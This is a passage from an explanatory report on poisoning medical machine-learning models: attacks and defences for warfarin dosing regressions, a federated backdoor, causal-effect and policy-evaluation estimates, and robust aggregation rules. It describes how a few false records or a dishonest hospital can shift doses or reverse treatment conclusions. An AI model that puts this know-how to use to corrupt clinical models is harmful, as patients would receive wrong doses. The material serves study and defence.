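The example also assumes that the median dose and the median change belong to the same patient, which the results do not show. Patients with low doses may well have had the largest percentage changes. If the lowest dose quantiles are paired with the largest changes, and every change is an increase, the LASSO predictions after the attack all fall between 68 and 80 mg. The poisoned model would then predict a similar, very high dose for almost everyone. This is only a reconstruction, but if it is right, a hospital could detect the attack by testing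 the model on a few of its own patients.

With a smaller share of false records, a poisoning rate of 8%, half of patients still had their dose changed by about 75% or more, though the researchers do not name the model for this figure. For a patient on 30 mg a week, a 75% change would mean either 52.5 mg, which risks bleeding, or 7.5 mg, which risks clotting.

A dishonest hospital in a federation would know less than this attacker because it cannot see the other hospitals' records, but that might not protect those hospitals much. Jagielski and colleagues also optimised false records against a substitute set of patients, then used those records to attack the original model. On the warfarin data, the resulting squared error was 9% higher for LASSO and 30% higher for ridge than when the attacker had the actual training records. However, the substitute patients apparently came from the same dataset,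 whereas one hospital's patients may not resemble another's.

These attacks were all indiscriminate. The same two-level problem could describe an attack on selected patients if $W$ measured the error for only those patients, but Jagielski and colleagues left that for future work.

### Refitting without the worst records

The same paper proposes a defence called TRIM, which tries to fit the model to the genuine records without knowing which ones they are:

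1. It fits the model to a random subset of the records, equal in size to the number believed to be genuine.
2. It calculates the model's error on every record.
3. It keeps the same number of records as before, choosing those with the smallest errors, and refits the model to them.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the error on the chosen records stops changing.

Suppose six similar patients have recorded doses of 28, 29, 30, 31, 32 and 90 mg, and the last is false. The average is 40 mg. The false record is 50 mg from the average and every genuine record is within 12 mg of it, so TRIM drops the false record and the average falls to 30 mg.

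In tests on warfarin doses, loans and house prices, TRIM kept the mean squared error of LASSO and ridge models within 1% of the unpoisoned models' error. But TRIM has to be told how many false records to drop. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) object that the original tests used the true number, which nobody would know in practice. TRIM leaves false records in if the estimate is too low and discards genuine patients' records if it is too high.

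The patients whose records TRIM discards would tend to have unusual needs, because the model predicts their doses badly. With one false record for every five genuine ones, Jagielski and colleagues' mathematical guarantee limits the average squared error of plain linear regression to 1.25 times that of the clean model, but only for an unspecified 80% of the genuine records. The other 20% could include every carrier of a rare variant. The guarantee also applies only to the best possible choice of records, which TRIM may not find. In the earlier ten-hospital example, half of the recorded carriers were false, so TRIM could just as easily have dropped the genuine ones.

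In federated learning, the server can't run TRIM, because TRIM has to calculate an error for each record and rank the records across the whole dataset, and the server receives only model updates. An honest hospital could run TRIM on its own data and might catch a patient or employee who had falsified a few entries, but a dishonest hospital could skip it. If most of a hospital's records were false, TRIM might keep those and discard the genuine ones, even if the hospital ran it honestly.

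### Two per cent of the data

Müller and colleagues tested a less capable attacker on the same warfarin data. This attacker did not know what kind of model would be trained and had data only from a separate sample of patients. The false records described realistic patients but gave them doses far from the right ones, though still within the permitted range.

False records made up 2% of the data. The researchers chose this share because 59 contributors had supplied the warfarin dataset, an average of 1.7% each. If the researchers split this dataset as they did the others in their study, the training data contained about 3,300 genuine records, and the attacker added about 66 false ones. An average contributor could have added that many only by falsifying nearly everything it sent.

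The table shows the average absolute error in the predicted dose, presumably in mg a week. A dose counts as acceptable if it is within 20% of the dose the patient needs. The last column gives the error with a defence called iTrim.

| Model | Error, clean data | Error, 2% false | Patients with an acceptable dose | Error after iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 22.3% fewer | 8.49 |
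| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22.3% fewer | 8.51 |
| Elastic net (combines both penalties) | 8.52 | 11.07 | 21.3% fewer | 8.51 |
| Kernel ridge (non-linear) | 8.41 | 10.98 | 21.1% fewer | 8.41 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 14.1% fewer | 11.19 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11.4% fewer | 9.86 |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 1.1% more | 8.41 |

The median error rose by about 30%. According to the abstract, the mean squared error "increases to 150 percent" with 2% of false records, which means it rose by 50%, not 150%. The other results support this reading, because across 26 datasets the squared error of most models grew steadily with the share of false records and doubled at 4%.

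The fall in acceptable doses is also relative. If 50 of 100 patients had received an acceptable dose before the attack, a 22% fall would leave 39.

Huber regression resisted the attack because it limits the influence of each record. With ordinary squared error, a record 50 mg away from the prediction influences the model ten times as much as one 5 mg away. Huber regression stops this influence from growing beyond a set distance. It was also as accurate as any of the other models on clean data.

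Jagielski and colleagues had found Huber regression unreliable. In one of their tests, on house prices, its error was more than three times that of an undefended model. The two groups used different attacks, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. Jagielski and colleagues searched for false records that resembled genuine ones but misled the model as much as possible, while Müller and colleagues used extreme false doses, which were easier to discount. Huber regression therefore looks useful against crude falsification, but not dependable against an attacker who can optimise every record.

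Unlike TRIM, Huber regression does not need to compare records across hospitals, so each hospital's software could apply it locally. Neither study tested this, but how well it worked would depend on the amount of local training. If every hospital took one step per round, the result would be the same as fitting all the records together, and the limit on each record's influence would hold across the federation. If hospitals took many steps, the model at a hospital with mostly false records would come to predict a false dose before the server averaged the models.

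iTrim deals with the unknown number of false records by running TRIM with several estimates. The error on the remaining training records falls sharply as TRIM removes false ones and then levels off, and iTrim picks the estimate at which this happens. It almost eliminated the damage from the 2% attack. But the levelling off was clear because the false doses were so extreme, and it would probably be harder to see with doses closer to the truth. iTrim also needs the individual records, so a federation's server could not run it either.

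### A backdoor in federated warfarin data

*Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression* (Simonov, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, comes closest to testing a federated dosing model. Simonov used records from 4,683 patients in the same warfarin dataset and built what he believed was the first backdoor for linear regression. It raised the recorded doses of patients whose characteristics fell within certain ranges and left other patients' records unchanged. The trigger was therefore a combination of traits that patients already had.

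He then divided the data among ten simulated participants, one to six of whom were dishonest, and weighted their models equally. A tenth of the data belonged to patients with the trigger, and he distributed these patients in two ways.

In one version, the dishonest participants held all the training records of patients with the trigger, so no honest participant had records that contradicted the false doses. A single dishonest participant raised the average predicted dose for these patients by about 80%, and five raised it by up to 450%. With up to five dishonest participants, the squared error reached 0.13 for patients with the trigger but stayed below 0.01 for other patients, on a scale where doses run from 0 to 1.

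In the other version, all ten participants had an equal share of these patients. Two or more dishonest participants still had an effect, but one had little or none. With one, about 10% of the records with the trigger were false, and honest participants supplied the rest. This is direct evidence from a dosing model that records from honest hospitals can counteract a natural trigger. Simonov considers the even distribution more realistic, which is reasonable for common traits. However, patients with a rare genotype could be concentrated in a few referral centres, which would be closer to the first version.

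Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about hospitals. Simonov built the trigger from the most common ranges of dozens of characteristics, so the affected patients were probably fairly typical and not a rare group that a doctor would recognise. The false doses were also so high that a simple limit on plausible doses might have caught many of the false records. About 85% of patients had doses in the lowest 15% of the range, and the attack moved a dose either to the top of the range or about halfway there, which for most patients is roughly three times their real dose or more.

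He also tested defences. When all the records were in one place, a standard outlier test worked well at low poisoning rates. With less than 3% of the warfarin data poisoned, it scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on a scale that reaches 1 when a test finds every false record and flags no genuine ones. At a poisoning rate of 6.9%, the score fell to about 0.7, because the false records had shifted the model towards them and so looked less unusual. Deleting them can also leave the model with few examples of that kind of patient.

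A federation's server could not run this test or TRIM, so for the federated version Simonov used FoolsGold, a defence that compares updates and gives less weight to participants whose updates are very similar. It assumes that several attackers pursuing the same goal will send similar updates. With two to six dishonest participants, FoolsGold reduced the error for patients with the trigger to nearly the same level as for everyone else. With only one, it made the attack stronger, because the attacker's update resembled nobody else's and so received more weight than the honest ones. This is a serious weakness for hospitals, where a single dishonest member is probably more likely than several working together.

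### Insulin and the missing experiments

There appears to be no published federated model for insulin dosing, or any published attack on one. Recent work has focused on tailoring advice to individual patients. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a system that advises people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes who measure their own blood glucose and inject insulin several times a day. The researchers tested it on simulated patients.

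If hospitals did train such a model together, its data might be harder to check than warfarin data, because many glucose readings come from the patient's own device, while a laboratory or clinic usually measures INR. Jagielski and colleagues mention, but did not test, a similar scenario in which an attacker controls a few devices and sends false sensor measurements to a model used for many patients.

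The most useful missing experiment on warfarin would treat each centre that contributed to the dataset as a separate participant. Simonov divided the data randomly among participants, except for the patients with the trigger, so the participants differed much less than real hospitals do. Larger differences could make false doses harder to detect, or they could make the attack less effective.

Nobody has shown what the optimised attack of Jagielski and colleagues would do under federated averaging, where false records affect the shared model only after several steps of local training. Small errors have also received little attention. All three studies measured attacks that caused large dose changes, but a dishonest drug company or hospital might want to shift doses by only 10% or 15% for one group of patients. Many of those doses would still count as acceptable under the 20% standard, and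 the effect on bleeding or clotting would be hard to detect without following many patients.

The experiments also stop at the predicted dose. In practice, a patient starting warfarin has repeated INR tests, and the doctor adjusts the dose in response. A wrong prediction would therefore matter most before those tests reveal it, and none of the three studies estimated how much harm could occur in that time.

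## How false records change which treatment appears to work

An accurate warfarin record contains the dose that suited the patient, but no record shows how a patient would have done under a different treatment. A hospital has to estimate this from patients who received the alternative, and those patients may have been sicker or healthier before treatment.

Suppose a drug raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points for everyone, and doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients.

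| Patients | Survived with the drug | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 severely ill | 240 of 400 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| 500 mildly ill | 95 of 100 (95%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| All 1,000 | 335 of 500 (67%) | 390 of 500 (78%) |

In the bottom row, the drug seems to reduce survival by 11 points. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in real data. The researchers trained an algorithm on 21,189 intensive-care stays and found that it was biased against aggressive treatment, because the patients who received the most treatment were also the most likely to die. The bias shrank when they grouped patients more carefully by how ill they were.

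The correction depends on the severity field. If someone scrambled that field so that it was unrelated to how ill the patients were, the adjusted estimate would change from a benefit of 10 points to a loss of about 11. A good drug would then look harmful even though every recorded treatment and outcome was true.

### A score for each patient

One standard way to make the adjustment is augmented inverse-probability weighting, which Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference*, describe along with simpler methods. It gives each patient a score, and the average score is the estimated treatment effect. The score is

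$$\varphi = \mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x) + \frac{A}{e(x)}\big(Y - \mu_1(x)\big) - \frac{1-A}{1-e(x)}\big(Y - \mu_0(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the patient's characteristics, $A$ is 1 if the patient received the treatment and 0 if not, and $Y$ is the outcome, for example 1 for survival and 0 for death. One fitted model predicts the outcome with treatment, $\mu_1(x)$, and without it, $\mu_0(x)$. Another predicts the patient's chance of receiving the treatment, $e(x)$, called the propensity.

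The difference $\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x)$ is the outcome model's predicted benefit for this patient. The next term applies only to treated patients and corrects the prediction for its error. If the model gave a treated patient a 90% chance of survival and the patient died, the error is −0.90. The last term does the same for untreated patients, with the sign reversed because a death without treatment raises the treatment's estimated benefit.

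The method divides each prediction error by the probability of the treatment that the patient received. If only 5% of a certain kind of patient receive the drug, the method multiplies the error for each treated patient by 20, because that patient represents 20 patients of that kind. Errors from genuine records roughly cancel out if the model's predictions are right on average, but false records can all produce errors in the same direction.

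Statisticians value doubly robust estimation because it gives the right answer in large samples if either the outcome model or the propensity model is correct. This protects against a badly chosen model, but Kim (2026) points out in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* that it doesn't protect against deliberately misleading records.

### Ten false deaths

Suppose a study of 1,000 patients finds a survival benefit of 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Someone adds ten false records of treated patients who died. They belong to a type of patient with a propensity of 0.05, for whom the model predicts survival of 0.90 with treatment and 0.80 without. If the fitted models stay as they were, each false record has a score of

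$$0.10 + \frac{1}{0.05}(0 - 0.90) = -17.9$$

The new estimate is

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.10 + 10 \times (-17.9)}{1{,}010} \approx -0.08$$

With the ten false records included, a treatment that saves ten of every hundred patients appears to kill eight. Six such records would have been enough to make the estimate negative. If the ten false patients had been of a type that receives the treatment half the time (a propensity of 0.5), each would have scored −1.7 and the estimate would have fallen only to 0.08. Nearly all of the drop therefore comes from how rarely patients like these receive the treatment.

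In practice, an analyst would usually refit both models after new records arrived, which usually changes the size of the shift. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients were of the rarely treated type, and ten of them received the drug, of whom nine survived. With the false records included, 20 appear to have received it, and nine of those 20 survived. If the analyst fits this type of patient separately, the refitted propensity rises to 9.5% and predicted survival with treatment falls to 45%. The estimated benefit for all patients is then about 0.006, which is close to zero but still positive.

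The average matters less for a personalised recommendation. For the 200 patients of this type, the refitted model estimates survival at 45% with treatment and 80% without, so it recommends against a drug that would have helped them. Refitting protects the overall estimate by treating the false deaths as if they were real outcomes for this group.

The same thing could happen in a model that uses no inverse weights, such as Makhija and colleagues' federated model. If few patients of some type have received a treatment, a handful of false records could largely determine what the model learns about those patients, although its shared layers might dilute the effect. The false records would also double the number of treated patients of this type, which might seem odd to a doctor who knew local practice.

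### Auditing how far an estimate could move

Kim proposes that analysts calculate this exposure before relying on an estimate. The audit doesn't detect whether anyone has added false records. It finds the largest change that a given number of plausible ones could cause:

1. The analyst lists candidate records that would pass ordinary checks. In Kim's tests, these take the characteristics of real patients and combine them with either treatment and with an unusually good or bad outcome.
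2. The analyst sets limits on how many added records could come from one patient profile, one contributor, one site and the whole network.
3. The software scores each candidate with the fitted models and ranks the candidates by how far each would move the estimate in a chosen direction.
4. It works down the ranking and accepts each record that doesn't exceed a limit.

With the models held fixed, adding $k$ records to $n$ genuine ones moves the estimate by

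$$\frac{1}{n+k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(\varphi_j - \hat\psi\big)$$

where $\varphi_j$ is the score of an added record and $\hat\psi$ is the original estimate. Kim proves that this simple ranking finds the worst possible set of records when the limits are nested, meaning that each contributor belongs to one site and each site to one network. The proof doesn't cover a contributor who works at several sites.

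For refitted models, the ranking is only approximate because refitting can absorb much of one record's effect and amplify another's. Kim adds a term to each candidate record's score for how it would change the fitted models, then refits them with the chosen records to measure the actual shift.

In a two-site example, the true treatment effect is 0.5, and the chance of treatment rises steeply with a single patient characteristic. A patient 1.4 standard deviations below the first site's average has about a 0.7% chance of being treated, and so would get a weight of about 150 if treated. The example allows at most one added record per profile, two per contributor, three per site and five overall. If the models are held fixed, the estimated effect turns negative after two added records, but with full refitting it stays positive until the fourth.

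Kim also simulated studies of 1,500 patients with a true effect of 0.5 and added 15 false records, or 1%. When every kind of patient had a reasonable chance of either treatment, the median shift in the estimated effect after refitting was 0.11. It rose to 0.41 when the treatment groups differed moderately and to 1.76 when they differed a great deal. Adding plausible records at random left the estimate almost unchanged. In the moderate case, the shift was 0.58 when the outcome model was wrong and 0.26 when the propensity model was wrong, so getting one of the two models right did not prevent the shift.

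Copying the worst record became less effective as the number of copies grew. In the moderate case, 0.5% copied records moved the estimate by 0.37, but 5% moved it by only 0.25 because the refitted models increasingly adapted to the copies. At 5%, false records spread over different patient profiles moved it by 0.51. A check for duplicates would therefore stop the cruder attack, which copies one record.

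#### Limits on contributors and sites

Kim's multisite simulation most closely resembles a medical federation. It covers 40 networks, each with eight sites, 20 contributors per site and ten genuine records per contributor. The attacker could add up to 80 false records to each network, equal to 5% of its genuine records, subject to the limits in the table. The figures are medians.

| Limits on added records | Shift, models fixed | Shift, models refitted | Largest share from one site |
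|---|---|---|---|
| One per patient profile | 4.47 | 0.605 | 36.9% |
| Also 32 in the whole network | 2.62 | 0.578 | 20.3% |
| Also four per site | 1.84 | 0.558 | 12.5% |
| Also one per contributor | 1.79 | 0.552 | 12.5% |

The full set of limits reduced the shift by 60% when the models were held fixed, but by only 9% when they were refitted, as an analyst would normally do. Cutting the attacker's allowance from 80 records to 32 made surprisingly little difference, probably because refitting had already absorbed most of the extra records' effect.

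The simulated attacker could place false records at all eight sites, and did so under the tighter limits. A single dishonest hospital could have placed only four under the site limit, so the table probably understates how much such a limit would help against one hospital. A network would have to apply the site limit to all new records from a hospital, because it wouldn't know which were false. The limit per contributor is even harder to enforce in a federation, since only the hospital can check who supplied each record.

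Capping the weights also offers protection. In the ten-record example, capping the weight at 5 instead of using 20 would change each false score from −17.9 to −4.4, and the estimate would fall to about 0.055 but remain positive. When Kim tested caps in the simulation with the greatest differences between treatment groups, a cap of 3 reduced the typical error under attack from 1.37 to 0.23. The error without an attack also fell slightly, but the outcome model in that simulation was correct. If the model is wrong about rarely treated patients, a cap weakens the correction from their genuine records. The hospital then has to choose between exposure to false records and an estimate that is biased even without them, and the choice mainly affects the patients it knows least about.

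Kim also derives a mathematical limit on the shift after refitting with capped weights. No simulated attack caused a shift beyond this limit, but the limit was typically more than 10,000 times larger than the actual shift, so it could rarely provide reassurance.

#### Sixteen records in a smoking study

Kim applied the audit to real data on 1,566 people in an American health survey, with quitting smoking as the treatment and weight change over ten years as the outcome. In the original data, quitting added an estimated 3.40 kg, with a standard error of 0.44 kg. Adding 16 records, or 1%, could lower this estimate by 1.34 kg or raise it by 1.48 kg, about three standard errors in either direction. Both results would fall outside the usual 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 4.3 kg.

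Adding 2% more records could shift the estimate down by 2.02 kg or up by 2.22 kg. At 5%, the estimate fell to about 0.04 kg but stayed positive. The conclusion that quitting leads to some weight gain was therefore fairly hard to reverse, but the estimated size of the gain was easy to change. For a drug with serious side effects, a change in the estimated size of an effect could be enough to alter the recommendation. Capping the statistical weights at 5 hardly changed the original estimate, and 16 added records could still shift it by 1.12 to 1.21 kg.

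These figures assume an attacker who knows the fitted models, and Kim worked with pooled data, not with hospitals that exchange updates. The multisite test used simulated contributors and sites. The results also depend heavily on the candidate list, which contains only patient profiles already in the data. An attacker who invented new profiles might do more damage, and one who faced stricter checks might do less. The audit is most useful for comparing two analyses of the same data, or two sets of limits, under the same assumptions.

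### Judging a treatment policy from old records

The sepsis treatment policy by Liu and colleagues chooses from 30 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. By its own estimates, about 70% of the doctors' recorded choices were worse than its recommendation. A hospital would want to check this estimate before letting the policy influence care, but testing it on patients could be dangerous.

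Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would have done from records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. One family of methods gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match what the policy would have chosen. The weight of a patient's record is

$$\rho = \prod_{t} \frac{p_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_{\text{doc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $s_t$ is the patient's recorded state at decision $t$ and $a_t$ is the treatment given. The top line is the probability that the policy would choose that treatment, and the bottom line is the probability that doctors would, which is a propensity for each decision.

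Because the method multiplies these ratios, the weights can become very large. Suppose the policy always picks one treatment, and doctors pick the same one half the time. Each match doubles the weight, so a patient whose treatment matches the policy's choice at all 18 decisions over three days gets a weight of 262,144, while a single mismatch makes the weight zero. A few patients can therefore determine the policy's estimated value, and a change to their recorded states can affect every ratio in the product.

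*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested how badly false data could distort the estimates from such methods. The attacker had the full dataset and knew the policy and the evaluation method. It altered only the recorded states, not the treatments or outcomes. It calculated how sensitive the policy's estimated value was to each record, then changed the records that affected it most, in the direction that increased the error.

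The tests used simulators, including one of HIV treatment with four options and one of cancer treatment with or without chemotherapy. Mountain Car is a standard test problem about driving a car uphill. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the typical error in the estimated value over ten runs.

| Method of evaluation | HIV | Cancer | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 343–441% | 0.9–1.0% | under 0.1% |
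| Weighted doubly robust | 140–893% | 3.4–3.7% | under 0.1% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 1.4–2.4% | 9.0–10.7% | 98–100% |
| Consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling | 0.1–0.2% | 0.5–0.6% | 47–99% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0–0.1% | 0.7% | 100% |

Bellman residual minimisation estimates the value of each state from the states that tend to follow it, rather than by weighting patients, so an error in a later state carries back to earlier ones. The weighted doubly robust method combines this approach with weights, and an attacker can mislead it through either part.

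The two methods at the bottom of the table divide by the sum of the weights, which Lobo and colleagues suggest stops any one record from counting too much. They were the most robust methods in both medical simulators but failed badly on Mountain Car, where the estimates from the top two methods barely changed. A hospital could reasonably run several methods and investigate any disagreement, but the tests don't support trusting any one method in general.

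Lobo and colleagues report that altering 3% to 5% of the states was enough to cause an error of more than 340% in the HIV simulator. The share is less certain than this suggests, because the caption of the table containing this result gives the altered fraction as 1.0, which by the paper's own definition would mean every record. Their separate tests at 5% also produced large errors in the HIV simulator, so the evidence of vulnerability doesn't depend on whether the caption is correct.

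The size of the changes is also hard to relate to entries in a patient's chart. The attacker could move each chosen state by up to half the typical distance between two states, which isn't obviously small. The states appear to be a neural network's internal summaries of the patient, and it is unclear whether any set of falsified test results would produce the altered summaries. When the researchers altered records at random by similar amounts, the errors were slight, so ordinary recording mistakes would probably do much less harm than a deliberate attack.

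An error much smaller than those in the HIV simulator could get a bad policy approved. Suppose 80% of patients survive under current care and 75% would survive under a new policy. If false records inflate the policy's estimated value by 10%, close to the worst result in the cancer simulator, its estimated survival rate rises to 82.5% and the hospital adopts it. An error of 340% would produce an impossible survival rate, which anyone would notice. An attacker could also make a good policy look worse than current care, and the hospital would reject it without learning how it would have performed.

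### When one hospital disagrees with the rest

In a federation, each hospital can estimate the treatment effect from its own patients and send only the result, which the other members can compare with theirs. If nine hospitals find a benefit of about 10 points and the tenth finds a loss of 8, an analyst can reduce the tenth's influence without seeing its records. But the tenth hospital may be honest and treat different patients. Two methods handle this problem differently.

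#### Trusting the hospital that will use the answer

Han, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Adaptive Causal Estimation (FACE) of Target Treatment Effects*, start from the hospital for whose patients the estimate is intended, called the target. The target estimates the effect from its own records by the weighted score described above. It then sends the other hospitals a summary of its patients' characteristics and its outcome model. Each of them reweights its own patients to resemble the target's and returns a result. An analysis centre combines the results as

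$$\hat\Delta = \hat\Delta_T + \sum_k \eta_k\big(\hat\Delta_k - \hat\Delta_T\big)$$

where $\hat\Delta_T$ is the target's own estimate, $\hat\Delta_k$ is hospital $k$'s estimate for the target's patients, and $\eta_k$ is the weight on hospital $k$. The centre chooses the weights to make the estimate as precise as possible, with a penalty of $\lambda\,|\eta_k|\,(\hat\Delta_k - \hat\Delta_T)^2$ for each hospital. Since the penalty uses the square of the disagreement, it grows quickly. If the target finds a benefit of 0.10, the penalty on a hospital that reports −0.08 is 324 times the penalty on one that reports 0.11. A large enough penalty reduces the weight to zero.

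Han and colleagues tested this in simulations with one target hospital and nine others, each with 200 patients. The true effect was 3.0 at the target and, in the hardest setting, 5.0 at all the others. As more hospitals differed from the target, FACE gave more weight to the target's data, and its accuracy approached that of using the target's data alone. Weighting hospitals by size produced large errors. In a comparison of two COVID-19 vaccines among 608,359 American veterans in five regions, FACE reduced standard errors by 26% to 67% compared with traditional methods, so using only the target's data would lose a lot of precision.

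FACE treats a dishonest hospital like any other source that disagrees with the target, so it would reject a large lie as readily as an honest difference. This protection requires that the target's own records are sound, that at least one of its two models is correct, and that the target does not include the dishonest hospital. However, FACE allows an analyst to define the target population as the patients of all the hospitals together. The dishonest hospital is then part of the anchor, and its weight there depends on its number of patients.

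Small lies are a more serious problem. Han and colleagues acknowledge that no method can detect a bias that is small compared with the uncertainty in the data, and that including a hospital with such a bias introduces an error nobody can correct. The confidence interval may then also be too narrow. Suppose the target hospital has 200 patients, half of them treated, and survival is 90% with treatment and 80% without. The estimated benefit is 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.05, so the hospital's own data are consistent with a benefit anywhere from 0 to 0.20. A false estimate of 0.02 from another hospital would look compatible with those data. If the target had 20,000 patients, the standard error would be 0.005 and the discrepancy would be detectable. Hospitals with few patients therefore gain the most from other hospitals' data but are the least able to tell when those data are false.

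#### Trusting the majority

Robust federated meta-learning, or RIFL, needs no trusted hospital. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Inference for Federated Meta-Learning*, assume instead that more than half of the sites share exactly the same true value, which could be a treatment effect. The remaining sites may differ from it by any amount. For a single effect, RIFL compares every pair of sites by

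$$\frac{|\hat\beta_l - \hat\beta_k|}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_l^2 + \hat\sigma_k^2}}$$

where $\hat\beta_l$ and $\hat\beta_k$ are the two sites' estimates and $\hat\sigma_l$ and $\hat\sigma_k$ are their standard errors. If the ratio is below a cutoff, the two sites vote for each other. A site joins the majority group if more than half of all sites, including itself, agree with it.

With ten hospitals, the cutoff is about 3.3. Suppose nine report a benefit of 0.10, the tenth is dishonest, and every standard error is 0.02, which would require about 1,250 patients per hospital. Two hospitals then count as disagreeing if their results differ by more than 0.092. If the tenth reports −0.08, it receives only its own vote and the method excludes it. If it reports 0.02, it stays in, but the plain average of all ten would be 0.092, so the false result would lower the estimated benefit by less than a percentage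 point.

The selection will sometimes be wrong, so RIFL uses repeated sampling to build a confidence interval that remains valid even if the votes haven't perfectly separated the majority from the rest. This gives it an advantage over FACE when a dishonest hospital's results stay close to those of the honest ones. In simulations, Guo and colleagues found that three simpler approaches, including one based on the median, gave intervals that missed the true value too often.

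The majority assumption is demanding in medicine because most hospitals must be honest and also share the same true effect. Suppose that of eleven hospitals, five honest ones share one effect and three honest ones, which treat older patients, share another. If the three dishonest hospitals report the second effect, six of the eleven agree on it, so a dishonest minority has decided the result. False records from a shared data supplier could be worse, because six honest hospitals that received the same ones would appear to agree.

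RIFL also gives each site one vote regardless of size, so a company that runs several hospitals would have several votes if each hospital counted as a site. Guo and colleagues applied RIFL to the risk of death among COVID-19 patients, with data from 16 healthcare centres that represented 275 hospitals in four countries. The influence of a single owner or supplier would depend on how such a network defined a site.

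Both methods were designed mainly to handle honest bias, such as different patients, poor data or a model that suits one hospital badly. A dishonest hospital, unlike an honest one, could choose its result to stay within the range that the method tolerates. Under FACE, it could roughly estimate that range from the target's outcome model. Both methods also accept each hospital's reported precision without checking it. And they compare one overall effect per hospital or target population, so false records about a rare type of patient could reverse the advice for that type while the hospital's overall estimate still agreed with the others.

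## How aggregation rules limit a dishonest hospital

FACE and RIFL limit the influence of a hospital whose estimated treatment effect disagrees with the others. A server can do something similar in every training round by replacing the weighted mean with an aggregation rule that limits how far any one update can move the shared model. Researchers call these rules "Byzantine-robust" because a "Byzantine" participant is one that might send anything. The server generally needs each hospital's separate update to apply them, but secure aggregation hides those updates.

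In their basic form, the rules below give every hospital the same weight. This means a hospital can't gain influence by claiming extra records, but it also reduces the influence of a large, honest hospital.

### Five ways to combine the updates

The ten hospitals from the earlier example illustrate how each rule works. Nine honest hospitals report average weekly warfarin doses of 27, 28, 29, 29, 30, 30, 31, 32 and 34 mg, and the tenth falsely reports 60 mg. In the formulas, $x_k$ is the update from hospital $k$, $x_{k,j}$ is its value for parameter $j$, $K$ is the number of hospitals and $q$ is the number of dishonest ones.

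The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately:

$$g_j = \operatorname{median}(x_{1,j}, \ldots, x_{K,j})$$

With ten hospitals, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth values, or 30 mg. It would still be 30 mg if the tenth hospital reported 6,000 mg. As long as fewer than half the hospitals are dishonest, the median stays within the range of the honest values.

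The trimmed mean drops a share $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define it as

$$g_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)K}\sum_{x \in U_j} x$$

where $U_j$ is the set of values that remain. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the server drops 60 and 27 and gets 30.375 mg. The rule can absorb as many dishonest hospitals as it drops values at each end. Alruwaili and Moulahi put the limit at twice that number, but this holds only if half of the dishonest hospitals report too much and half too little. If two hospitals both reported 60 mg, one of them would survive the trimming.

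Krum chooses one hospital's entire update. For each update, the server finds the $K-q-2$ others that are closest to it and adds up the squared distances. It then uses the update with the lowest total:

$$\text{Krum} = \arg\min_{x_k} \sum_{l \in N(k)} \lVert x_k - x_l \rVert^2$$

Here $N(k)$ is the set of closest updates. With one dishonest hospital in ten, the server compares each estimate with its seven nearest neighbours. The false value scores 6,023, while the estimates 29 and 30 tie for the lowest score at 20. The server would use one of these and discard the estimates from the other nine hospitals. The Multi-Krum variant averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

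Clipping keeps every update but shortens those that are too long. In the centred version, the server measures each hospital's distance from a starting guess $v$ and limits it to $\tau$:

$$g = v + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (x_k - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_k - v\rVert}\right)$$

If $v$ is 30 mg and $\tau$ is 4 mg, the false report counts as 34 mg and the result is 30.4 mg. In one round, each dishonest hospital can move the result by at most $\tau/K$ from the guess $v$. The rule therefore doesn't suddenly fail at a particular number of dishonest hospitals, but the total damage grows with each one.

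FLTrust uses a small dataset that the server holds and trusts. The server trains on this dataset to get its own update, $x_0$, and compares the direction of every hospital's update with it, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, describe. The measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x_k, x_0) = \frac{x_k \cdot x_0}{\lVert x_k\rVert\,\lVert x_0\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the two updates point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The server compares each hospital's update with one based on the server's own trusted data, so this approach depends on that data rather than on an honest majority. With a single parameter such as an average dose, the score can only be 1 or −1. It would not distinguish a small increase from a huge one, so the server would also have to limit the size of the updates.

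| Rule | Result if the tenth hospital reports 60 mg | Result if it reports 34 mg | Dishonest hospitals tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33 mg | 30.4 mg | None |
| Median | 30 mg | 30 mg | Fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | 30.375 mg | 30.375 mg | One (in general, the number dropped at each end) |
| Krum | 29 or 30 mg | 29 or 30 mg | Fewer than a quarter, with the bucketing step described below |
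| Clipping at 4 mg from 30 mg | 30.4 mg | 30.4 mg | No fixed number; each adds up to 0.4 mg |
| FLTrust | Depends on the trusted data | Depends on the trusted data | No fixed number if the trusted data are sound |

The trimmed mean is 30.375 mg in both cases because the server drops one high value and an honest hospital's 27 mg, which leaves a 34 mg value in the average. Trimming therefore limits the bias without removing it. It does barely better than the plain mean when the dishonest hospital reports 34 mg. The median does better here partly by luck, because two honest hospitals report 30 mg. If the tenth hospital had reported a very low dose, the median would have been 29.5 mg.

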